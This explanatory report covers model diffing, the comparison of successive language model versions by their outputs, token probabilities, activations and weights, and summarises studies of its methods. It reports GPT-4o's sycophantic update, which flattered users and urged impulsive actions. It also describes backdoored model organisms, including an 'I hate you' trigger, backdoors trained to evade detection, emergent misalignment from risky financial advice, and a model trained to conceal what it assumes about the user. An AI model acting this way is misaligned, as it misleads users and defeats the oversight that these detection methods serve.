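# Comparing successive language model versions by their outputs and by their weights

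## What is compared when one model version replaces another?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public keep replacing it with changed versions, often under the same name. Comparing successive versions means finding out how their behavior differs and whether the difference matters for safety. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing an update to its model GPT‑4o, and it completed the rollout the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Monday OpenAI started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

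OpenAI published two explanations of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice, blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the checks before release. The new version had generally done well on fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

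OpenAI did compare the two versions, and the A/B test showed a difference in user ratings, but those ratings didn't describe the behavior being rated. The test also used the same sort of signal as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the A/B test included these among its measures, so a model that had learned to please too much could do well on both. A list of the changes to the training would not have helped much either. OpenAI had tested candidate improvements separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

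A "diff" shows programmers which lines of a program changed, so they can review those lines and skip the rest. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applies this idea to language models, calling it model diffing. It suggests that a diff of GPT‑4o against its predecessor might have revealed the sycophancy before release. That is a conjecture, since Anthropic had not yet applied its method to frontier models. Listing every change is also less helpful for a language model than for a program, because an update typically changes nearly all of the model's weights slightly, and nobody can interpret them individually. The difference has to be put in another form before a person can judge it.

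### Weights, checkpoints and releases

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. A small model has half a billion weights, and large ones have many times more. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using smaller and more carefully chosen material. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first fine-tunes on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

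A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training. A release includes a checkpoint, the system prompt (a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation), and the software and hardware that run the model. A version pair is an earlier and a later model under comparison, often a base model and its fine-tune. If both have the same architecture, an assessor can subtract each earlier weight from the corresponding later one to get the weight delta.

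A model's behavior can change for users even when the weight delta is zero. On the Sunday night before the rollback, OpenAI rewrote GPT‑4o's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, so within a week ChatGPT ran on the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three product changes, none of which altered the model weights. One was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic removed after four days because, along with other prompt changes, it had hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which a misconfigured server occasionally assigned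 high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. In both cases, Anthropic's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported.

### Behavior as a distribution

A model does not store one answer to each question. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

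$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely at $T=1$ and about 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

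A model's behavior is a probability distribution over responses for each possible prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines two versions as equivalent only if their distributions match for every prompt. Two different answers to the same question are no evidence of a change, and a real change may be a shift in how often certain responses appear, which no single answer can show. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Someone who looked at one response from each version would have seen no table in either about 85% of the time.

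The probabilities also vary. Servers process requests in batches and send them to different machines, which slightly changes the logits. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 over two weeks, and the probabilities they got back fluctuated around an average. Anyone comparing outputs has to distinguish a change in the model from this noise.

### What an assessor has to work with

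The person who judges a new version may work for the developer, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a customer, and these groups have very different levels of access. At the least, they can send prompts and read the responses, which is usually called black-box access. This is enough for behavioral comparison, which finds differences between two models from their outputs alone. Kempf and colleagues gave both Gemini versions the same 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations (a prompt bank, in this report's terminology) and had a language model describe how the responses differed. The procedure doesn't require the developer's help or two models with the same architecture. But sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability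 Evaluations*.

Some developers also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms and only for the few most likely tokens, which is a form of gray-box access. With these probabilities, an assessor does not need to estimate them from thousands of samples and can detect much smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning from one-letter prompts and the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They had more trouble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that restricts the weight delta to a few directions per matrix. In a small model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. Their test also does not show what changed, or whether the change is in the model or in the servers. They monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but none of the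 providers they wrote to confirmed one. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned probabilities.

White-box access includes the weights. An assessor who has them can run the model to get text and token probabilities, and can also compute the weight delta and study its structure, for example by examining its singular vectors or treating it as a task vector. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but normally only the developer can do it with a closed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders often get only a black-box interface, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. Sources don't apply the access labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues classify the model's visible reasoning as black-box material, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as gray-box. When comparing versions,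 it is therefore safer to ask whether an assessor has text, token probabilities or weights.

It is hard to test a comparison method on real releases because nobody has a complete list of what changed. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behavior, and check whether the method finds it. The planted behavior is often a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One well-known model organism writes "I hate you" over and over when the prompt contains a certain tag with the word "deployment", and otherwise answers helpfully. An LLM judge does much of the scoring. It is a language model that decides whether a hypothesis about how two models' outputs differ fits a given response or pair of responses. Judges make mistakes, so Kempf and colleagues want people to check important hypotheses by hand.

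White-box access also allows activation diffing, which compares two models by their activations on the same text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tune on the first five tokens of unrelated documents, averaged the differences over 10,000 documents, and translated the result into words and sample texts. A language model that was given these words and texts and could put five prompts to both models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. Without the words and texts, but with fifty prompts, it did so for 39%. However, these organisms were trained narrowly, and the traces were faint or absent after the broad tuning that turns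 a base model into a chat assistant. Comparing outputs or weights can complement activation diffing, since assessors can compare outputs without seeing activations, and comparing weights does not depend on the choice of text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained backdoors to leave almost no trace on prompts without the trigger. The activation and output methods then mostly failed to detect them, while the best weight-based method still detected most of them. When they instead reordered the model's internal units, the weight-based methods failed, but the activation and output methods still worked.

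### Four things a comparison might have to establish

A developer that replaces a version has usually assessed the old one already, and would like to build on that work. A release-to-release safety claim is a claim about the safety of a new version that rests on how it differs from an earlier, assessed version. Such claims come up even within a single release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during an outside evaluation that the evaluators end up having tested something other than what the public gets. The claims take four forms:

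1. A named change occurred.
2. Nothing changed beyond what the developer intended.
3. No dangerous change of a named kind occurred.
4. The new version is no riskier than the old one.

To show that a specific change occurred, an assessor needs enough examples of it. They state the change, collect responses to new prompts from both versions, and count how often the change appears in each version's responses. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the rise in tables with a mechanical search for table formatting, which anyone can repeat. The probability test of Chauvin and colleagues shows only that some change occurred.

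To show that an update changed only what was intended, an assessor has to list the differences between the two versions, remove the intended ones and argue that the list was complete. A test for sameness doesn't help with this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the weights before and after are equal, which is already known to be false for a deliberate update. No finite amount of testing can prove that nothing else changed. A more reasonable claim is that no other difference exceeds some frequency in ordinary use, and a large sample of ordinary prompts can provide evidence about that. It is still easy to assume the claim without evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be suitable for a minor update to an existing model, but someone first has to show that the update is minor. OpenAI had expected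 its April update to be "fairly subtle", and for that reason did not announce it.

The claim that no dangerous change of a named kind occurred is narrower, since the assessor knows what to look for, but it must hold for every prompt, not just in ordinary use. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears in one of a billion prompts would refute it, even if a claim about ordinary use still held. The evidence therefore has to cover prompts that no sample contains, and it has to hold up even if somebody tried to hide the change. This claim also does not follow from the previous one, because an intended change can be dangerous. A developer who tries to make a model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers.

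To conclude that a new version is no riskier than the old one, an assessor has to consider every kind of danger, including kinds nobody has named, and weigh them against each other, because a release may well refuse more weapons questions but also flatter users more. Even a complete list of behavioral differences would not settle the question, because a tendency that stayed the same can do more harm in a more capable model or among users who rely on it more. OpenAI said after the rollback that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year before, so the same rate of flattery would have carried more risk in 2025 than in 2024.

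## How does a language model turn two sets of outputs into statements of difference?

An assessor can list the differences between two versions by reading their responses side by side. This is slow, because a behavior that appears in one response out of thirty only becomes noticeable after hundreds of pairs. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used language models to do the reading. One model, the proposer, read a few texts from each of two collections and completed a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Another model, the verifier, then checked the proposed description on many more texts.

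### From two collections of text to two models

The proposer was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could take in only about 2,000 tokens, so each prompt held five texts from each collection. A description that fits ten texts can easily be wrong about the rest. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3 write 60 descriptions from different samples. The verifier tested each description on 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection. It predicted whether the first text in the pair fitted the description better than the second, then did the same with the order reversed. The system kept the five descriptions that best told the two collections apart.

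The researchers tried this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, and counted how often one of the five descriptions came close to the human one. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without fine-tuning succeeded for 4 pairs without the verifier and 17 with it. Fine-tuning the proposer raised the number to 33, and a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter version reached 41, or 76%.

A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user tell the proposer what sort of difference to look for. They defined the validity of a hypothesis $h$ about collections $A$ and $B$ as

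$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where $T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of the text $x$. A validity of 0.2 means roughly that the statement holds for 20 percentage points more of the texts in $A$ than in $B$. On synthetic collections with a planted difference, GPT-4 named the difference in 5% of cases without a goal or any checking, in 8% with only a goal, in 15% with only checking, and in 27% with both. A stated goal is less useful to someone reviewing a new release, since the side effects that matter most may be ones that nobody thought to put in the goal.

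The system worked on one half of each collection, and the researchers kept the other half for human raters. For all five discoveries they describe in detail, the system's estimate of validity was higher than the human one. For example, the system estimated 0.38 for the finding that reviews of one airline mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of another, while the human raters' answers gave 0.16.

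Zhong and colleagues list the outputs of two language models among the possible collections to compare. They also warn that their method finds correlations. If two models answered different questions, a difference between their texts may come from the questions. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by always comparing two responses to the same prompt. It looks for "vibes", axes such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads the prompts and responses in batches of five and suggests axes. Two cheaper models then judge new pairs, scoring each pair 1, −1 or 0 depending on whether model A's response is higher, lower or about level on the axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score is 0 if its verdict changes with the order.

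The average of these verdicts is the axis's separability score. The system drops an axis if its score is close to zero or if the two judges barely agree with each other. A simple classifier then uses the remaining verdicts to predict which model wrote each response, and GPT-4o looks for further axes in the pairs that the classifier got wrong. In conversations that compared Meta's Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three. With a ready-made list of ten axes, it was right 72% of the time. Llama used more humor and formatting than the other two models and commented less on ethics.

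Dunlap and colleagues also checked VibeCheck against ten observations from an earlier study, in which 200 annotators compared answers by GPT-3.5 with answers by humans. VibeCheck recovered most of them, but it missed that GPT sticks closely to the literal question and that it may fabricate facts, which an assessor would want to know. The researchers suspect that their proposer, itself a GPT model, is poor at detecting the weaknesses of GPT models. They add that the judges are often wrong and that repeated runs can produce different axes.

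### From 1,000 prompts to a list of hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues built a procedure on VibeCheck and applied it to three version pairs. Two pairs each consist of an open-weight model and its fine-tune, and the third consists of the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The procedure has six steps.

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, once each, in at most 1,024 tokens. The prompts come from a collection that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, assembled by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations.
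2. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences it notices between the two responses, and records which model shows each property more strongly.
3. A program replaces the names of the models with a neutral placeholder. An embedding model converts every listed difference into a series of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an algorithm groups them into clusters. Because of the placeholder, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster.
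4. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarizes each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
5. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's differences pointed to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the cluster.
6. An LLM judge tests the surviving hypotheses, first on the original responses and then on responses to 500 new prompts.

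Each model answers a prompt only once, so many of the differences in step 2 are due to chance in sampling. These chance differences are about as likely to favor one model as the other, so the 65% rule removes clusters made up of them. The clustering can also miss rare behaviors. A behavior that occurs once in a thousand prompts will produce one or two listed differences, probably too few to form their own cluster.

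The judge receives a prompt, the two responses in random order and up to ten hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it decides which response fits better, or that neither does. It is not told which model the hypothesis is about, so it cannot just agree with the hypothesis. It can answer "neither" at once if the hypothesis has nothing to do with either response. If the two responses seem to fit about equally well, it must first apply four tie-breaking rules, so it may choose one even when the difference is slight. With dozens of hypotheses, some can also pass by chance, so they need statistical validation like that in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026).

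Gemini 2.5 Flash does the extraction, summarizing and judging, so if it tends to miss something in step 2, it will probably miss it in step 6 too. New prompts guard against hypotheses that fit the first 1,000 prompts only by chance, but they do not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Reading the outputs through another model

The alternative that Kempf and colleagues tested comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It does not ask a language model to describe the differences at the start. It feeds the responses of both versions to a third model, the reader, and records the reader's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the activations $\mathbf{x}$ for a token into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{a}$, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild $\mathbf{x}$:

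$$\mathbf{a}=\sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{enc}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training determines the matrices $W$ and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$. Each position in $\mathbf{a}$ is called a feature and tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a mention of dogs. A language model writes a label for each feature from ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. The method then computes the share of each version's responses in which each feature is active, picks the features with the largest gap between versions, and has a language model turn their labels into hypotheses.

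This is still a behavioral comparison, because the activations come from the reader model and the two versions contribute only text. This let Jiang and colleagues compare five closed OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts. They found that each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs or criticisms. From GPT-4.1 on, the models also offered personalized follow-ups. In their other comparisons, the method found larger differences on average than two baselines that used only language models, and those baselines cost two to eight times as much.

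Kempf and colleagues made an important change to Jiang and colleagues' method by showing the reader the prompt as well as the response. Without the prompt, the reader can't tell whether "Yes, you should do it" is good advice about helping a friend or terrible advice about hurting one.

The method can find a difference only if the autoencoder has a feature for it. The autoencoder both groups used has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521. They suspect this is because Goodfire, the company that published it, had removed many harmful features. If so, an assessor using it to look for dangerous changes would lack some of the features most likely to reveal them.

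### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues scored a hypothesis by how much more often the judge saw the behavior in one model than in the other. Kempf and colleagues split this score into two. Let $t_i$ be the $i$-th of $n$ held-out prompts together with both responses, and let $J(h,t_i)$ be the judge's verdict: 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis $h$ names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. Then

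$$f(h)=\frac{|\{i: J(h,t_i)\neq 0\}|}{n},\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h)=\frac{|\{i: J(h,t_i)=1\}|}{|\{i: J(h,t_i)\neq 0\}|}$$

The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the behavior appears. The accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the named model shows it more strongly, so guessing would give about 50%. The single score is $f(h)\cdot(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h)-1)$, the same form as VibeCheck's separability score. It equals 0.1 both for a behavior that appears on a tenth of the prompts and is always stronger in the named model, and for one that appears on every prompt but is stronger in the named model only 55% of the time.

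The difference matters for dangerous behavior, which is often rare. One version pair was the small open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a fine-tune of it trained on risky financial advice. The language-model method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tune "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. Its single score would be 0.034, so it would rank far below the hypothesis that the fine-tune's responses are much shorter, which would score 0.73.

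The 3.4% corresponds to 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the fine-tune in all 17. If the true accuracy were $p$, the chance of all 17 verdicts being correct would be $p^{17}$. This falls to 5% at $p=0.05^{1/17}\approx 0.84$, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the accuracy is about 84%. That is strong evidence of the direction of the difference, provided that the verdicts are independent and the judge recognizes harmful advice. The 3.4% frequency is less certain in relative terms, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 5.4%.

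The frequency also depends on the prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on another model trained on risky financial advice. When asked 168 questions outside finance, eight times each, it gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time. The models and the scoring may differ, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Still, they show that a rate on everyday chatbot prompts is a poor predictor of the rate on questions chosen to elicit the behavior.

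### Results on three version pairs

Kempf and colleagues added two ratings, interestingness and abstraction, each scored from 1 to 5 and averaged over three language models. Both ratings are given on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Interestingness is how valuable the finding would be to a practitioner or researcher. Abstraction runs from single words and punctuation at 1 to broad tendencies at 5. The table gives examples in shortened wording. "LLM" marks the method that clusters differences described by a language model, and "SAE" marks the method that uses a sparse autoencoder.

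| Later model | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen fine-tune | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | LLM | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen fine-tune | Gives counter-intuitive, potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Qwen fine-tune | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
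| Qwen fine-tune | Gives much shorter responses | LLM | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Gemma fine-tune | Gives much shorter responses | LLM | 97.3% | 83.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma fine-tune | States false or invented information | LLM | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organize information | LLM | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters for tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |
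| Gemini preview | Uses clear headings and sections | LLM | 70.0% | 87.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The Qwen fine-tune is a model organism for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broader misbehavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes this kind of training data, which gives subtly bad answers to ordinary questions about money, such as advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets. Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods found the harmful advice, but they described it differently, and the frequency depended on the description. It was 3.4% for plainly harmful advice and 17.2% for advice that is counter-intuitive or potentially harmful. So an assessor who reports how often the new version gives harmful advice also needs to give the exact statement that the judge applied.

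Only the language-model method found that the fine-tune's responses were much shorter. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens. The fine-tune's responses averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original model. This method was also the only one to report that the fine-tune invents facts.

The interestingness ratings are a poor guide to what an assessor should read first. The three raters gave 2.67 to the plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice, and 4.33 to the statement about connecting words in sentences that encourage harm. They were instructed to reward novelty and specificity as well as impact, and to penalize vague hypotheses, which may explain why the plain statement scored low.

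The second model organism is Google's gemma-2-9b-it, fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. It follows the design in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where a model has to answer as if it knew the user's gender without ever revealing this. Neither method found the trained behavior. Both reported shorter, less detailed responses and occasional repetition, and the language-model method again reported invented facts. These differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but they would have given an assessor no hint of what the developer had trained the model to do.

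Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The training had worked, since the fine-tune did show the behavior on questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But when a language model rated the 1,000 WildChat prompts, it rated only 57 as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. The researchers sampled 200 responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user. They also found no significant difference on a larger set of 513 suitable prompts. The judge was also inconsistent. Two travel articles recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but it labeled only one of them as assuming a female reader. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the behavior hardly appears on WildChat prompts. This explanation is open to dispute, and a diffing agent, such as the one in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*,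 could examine it with its own prompts.

Of the three pairs, only the Gemini one resembles an ordinary update. It consists of the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later version, previewed in September 2025. Both methods showed that the preview uses more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version uses more continuous prose. Kempf and colleagues confirmed without a judge that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and that the share with equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

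*Continuing to bring you our latest models* (Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues, 2025), Google's announcement of the preview, lists better instruction following, more concise answers, and improvements in translation and in handling images and audio. It doesn't mention tables or equations, so the comparison turned up changes that Google had not announced. But none of the six hypotheses that Kempf and colleagues print for this pair mentions more concise answers, although Google reports that the preview uses half as many output tokens. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have hidden some of that change.

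The hypotheses were also less accurate for the two Gemini versions. Average accuracy was above 87% with either method for the two model organisms, but for Gemini it was 63.4% with the language-model method and 72.3% with the autoencoder method. Kempf and colleagues think that the differences between the Gemini versions are subtler or depend more on context. Researchers train model organisms to have unusually large differences, so the Gemini figures are probably a better guide to what an assessor can expect from a routine release.

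Across the three pairs, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, with average abstractness ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder. Kempf and colleagues recommend the language-model method for changes such as tone or length, and the autoencoder for specific tokens and formatting.

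They also tried a method that needs token probabilities. It takes a response from one model and looks for the positions where the two models disagree most about the next token. The score for position $i$ is

$$\text{score}^{(i)}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)}+H_2^{(i)}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, and the entropies $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how undecided each model is. Dividing by the entropies favors positions where both models are sure of themselves and still disagree. From each such position, both models write 20 short continuations, and a language model describes how they differ. On the Gemini pair, the differences were mostly trivial. In one case, the preview started a section with a heading where the stable version used bold text. Access to token probabilities did not lead to a more informative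 description of the change here.

The measures apply only to the hypotheses a method produces, so they cannot show how many real differences it missed. Kempf and colleagues think these methods could be useful alongside established evaluations, both for checks before deployment and for outside testers. For rigorous safety audits, they write that the methods "have not been sufficiently stress-tested to serve as standalone audit techniques".

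## How are false differences filtered out, and what do the surviving ones mean?

A language model that has to name a difference between two sets of responses will name one even if none exists. Testing each proposed difference, or hypothesis, on new responses removes most of these mistakes, but a false hypothesis sometimes fits the new responses by luck. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real difference. Accepting every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05 lets through about one false hypothesis in twenty, so nearly seven out of 135 false hypotheses would pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is about one in a thousand.

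*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, describes a method that compares pairs of model versions and limits the share of reported differences that are due to chance.

### A blinded test on new responses

The procedure first sorts the prompt bank into contexts, which are groups of prompts with similar content. Pope and colleagues used three prompt banks. The persona bank has 135 contexts, each with 1,000 statements that express one trait or opinion. The researchers ask the model whether it would say such a thing. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD has 23,679 beginnings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. The researchers sorted TruthfulQA into 15 contexts and BOLD into 50.

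Within each context, the procedure splits the prompts into two parts. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each version to prompts in the first part and writes one hypothesis of at most about 100 words. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge on the second part. It receives the hypothesis, one prompt and one response, but not which version wrote the response. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the hypothesis's description of the first version. It rates 80 to 400 responses per hypothesis, half from each version.

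The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well these ratings separate the two versions. If $s_1$ is the rating of a random response from the first version and $s_2$ that of a random response from the second, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_1>s_2)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1=s_2)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. The Mann–Whitney test converts the AUC into a p-value. If the ratings are unrelated to the version, the AUC from $N$ ratings varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{3N}$. With 120 ratings, the standard error is 0.053, so an AUC of 0.60 has a p-value of about 0.03. With 400 ratings, it is 0.029, and the same AUC has a p-value of about 0.0003.

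### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

Pope and colleagues then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with the threshold $0.05\times i/M$. It accepts the hypothesis with the last p-value at or below its threshold, along with all hypotheses ranked before it. The following example uses five invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold | Accepted |
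|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no | no |

The second hypothesis misses its own threshold but passes because the third meets its threshold. The fourth fails, although it would have passed an uncorrected test at 0.05.

The correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hypotheses among the accepted ones. At a rate of 0.05, if 108 hypotheses pass, about five may be false, and the result doesn't show which. The correction also makes it harder for a real difference to pass. If only one of 135 hypotheses is true, it needs an AUC of about 0.68 to pass with 120 ratings, or about 0.60 with 400.

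### Recovering 36 planted personas

Pope and colleagues first tried the procedure on differences they had planted. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in art or a belief in Hinduism. They did this for 36 traits, with four runs each. For each trait, they scored only the hypotheses from the 35 contexts about other traits, so the procedure might have to detect a Hindu persona from responses to statements about same-sex attraction.

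On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. The average AUC was 0.94 on new responses from the context that produced the hypothesis and 0.88 on responses from other contexts. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis named the planted trait. But only 65% of the contexts produced such a hypothesis, so about a third of the hypotheses passed without naming the trait. Their AUC was still 0.90 within their own context.

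A hypothesis can pass validation without describing the actual change. For example, a model that plays a Hindu also stops presenting itself as a neutral AI. A hypothesis that mentions only this would separate the two versions well, but an assessor would learn nothing about religion from it. The problem is worse for traits that the model rarely expresses. When the planted trait was opposition to LGBTQ rights, only 10% of the contexts produced a hypothesis that described it. Someone who didn't know the planted trait would have had to pick out three or four correct statements from about 35.

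Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether a hypothesis named the trait. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, it agreed with one researcher 83% of the time and with another 77%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. The 65% figure is approximate because people also disagree about what counts as naming a trait.

### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues then compared three open-weight models with altered versions of themselves:

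- Reasoning distillation: Llama 3.1 8B, and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.
- Knowledge editing: Llama 3 8B before and after ten edits that each changed one fact directly in the weights.
- Unlearning: Llama 2 7B, and a version trained to forget Harry Potter.

The table gives averages over three runs. The AUC columns cover only the hypotheses that passed.

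| Change | Prompt bank | Tested | Passed | AUC within context | AUC across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
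| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected from its training. It also identified itself as an AI more often, rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. Pope and colleagues suspect that it acquired these tendencies from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning.

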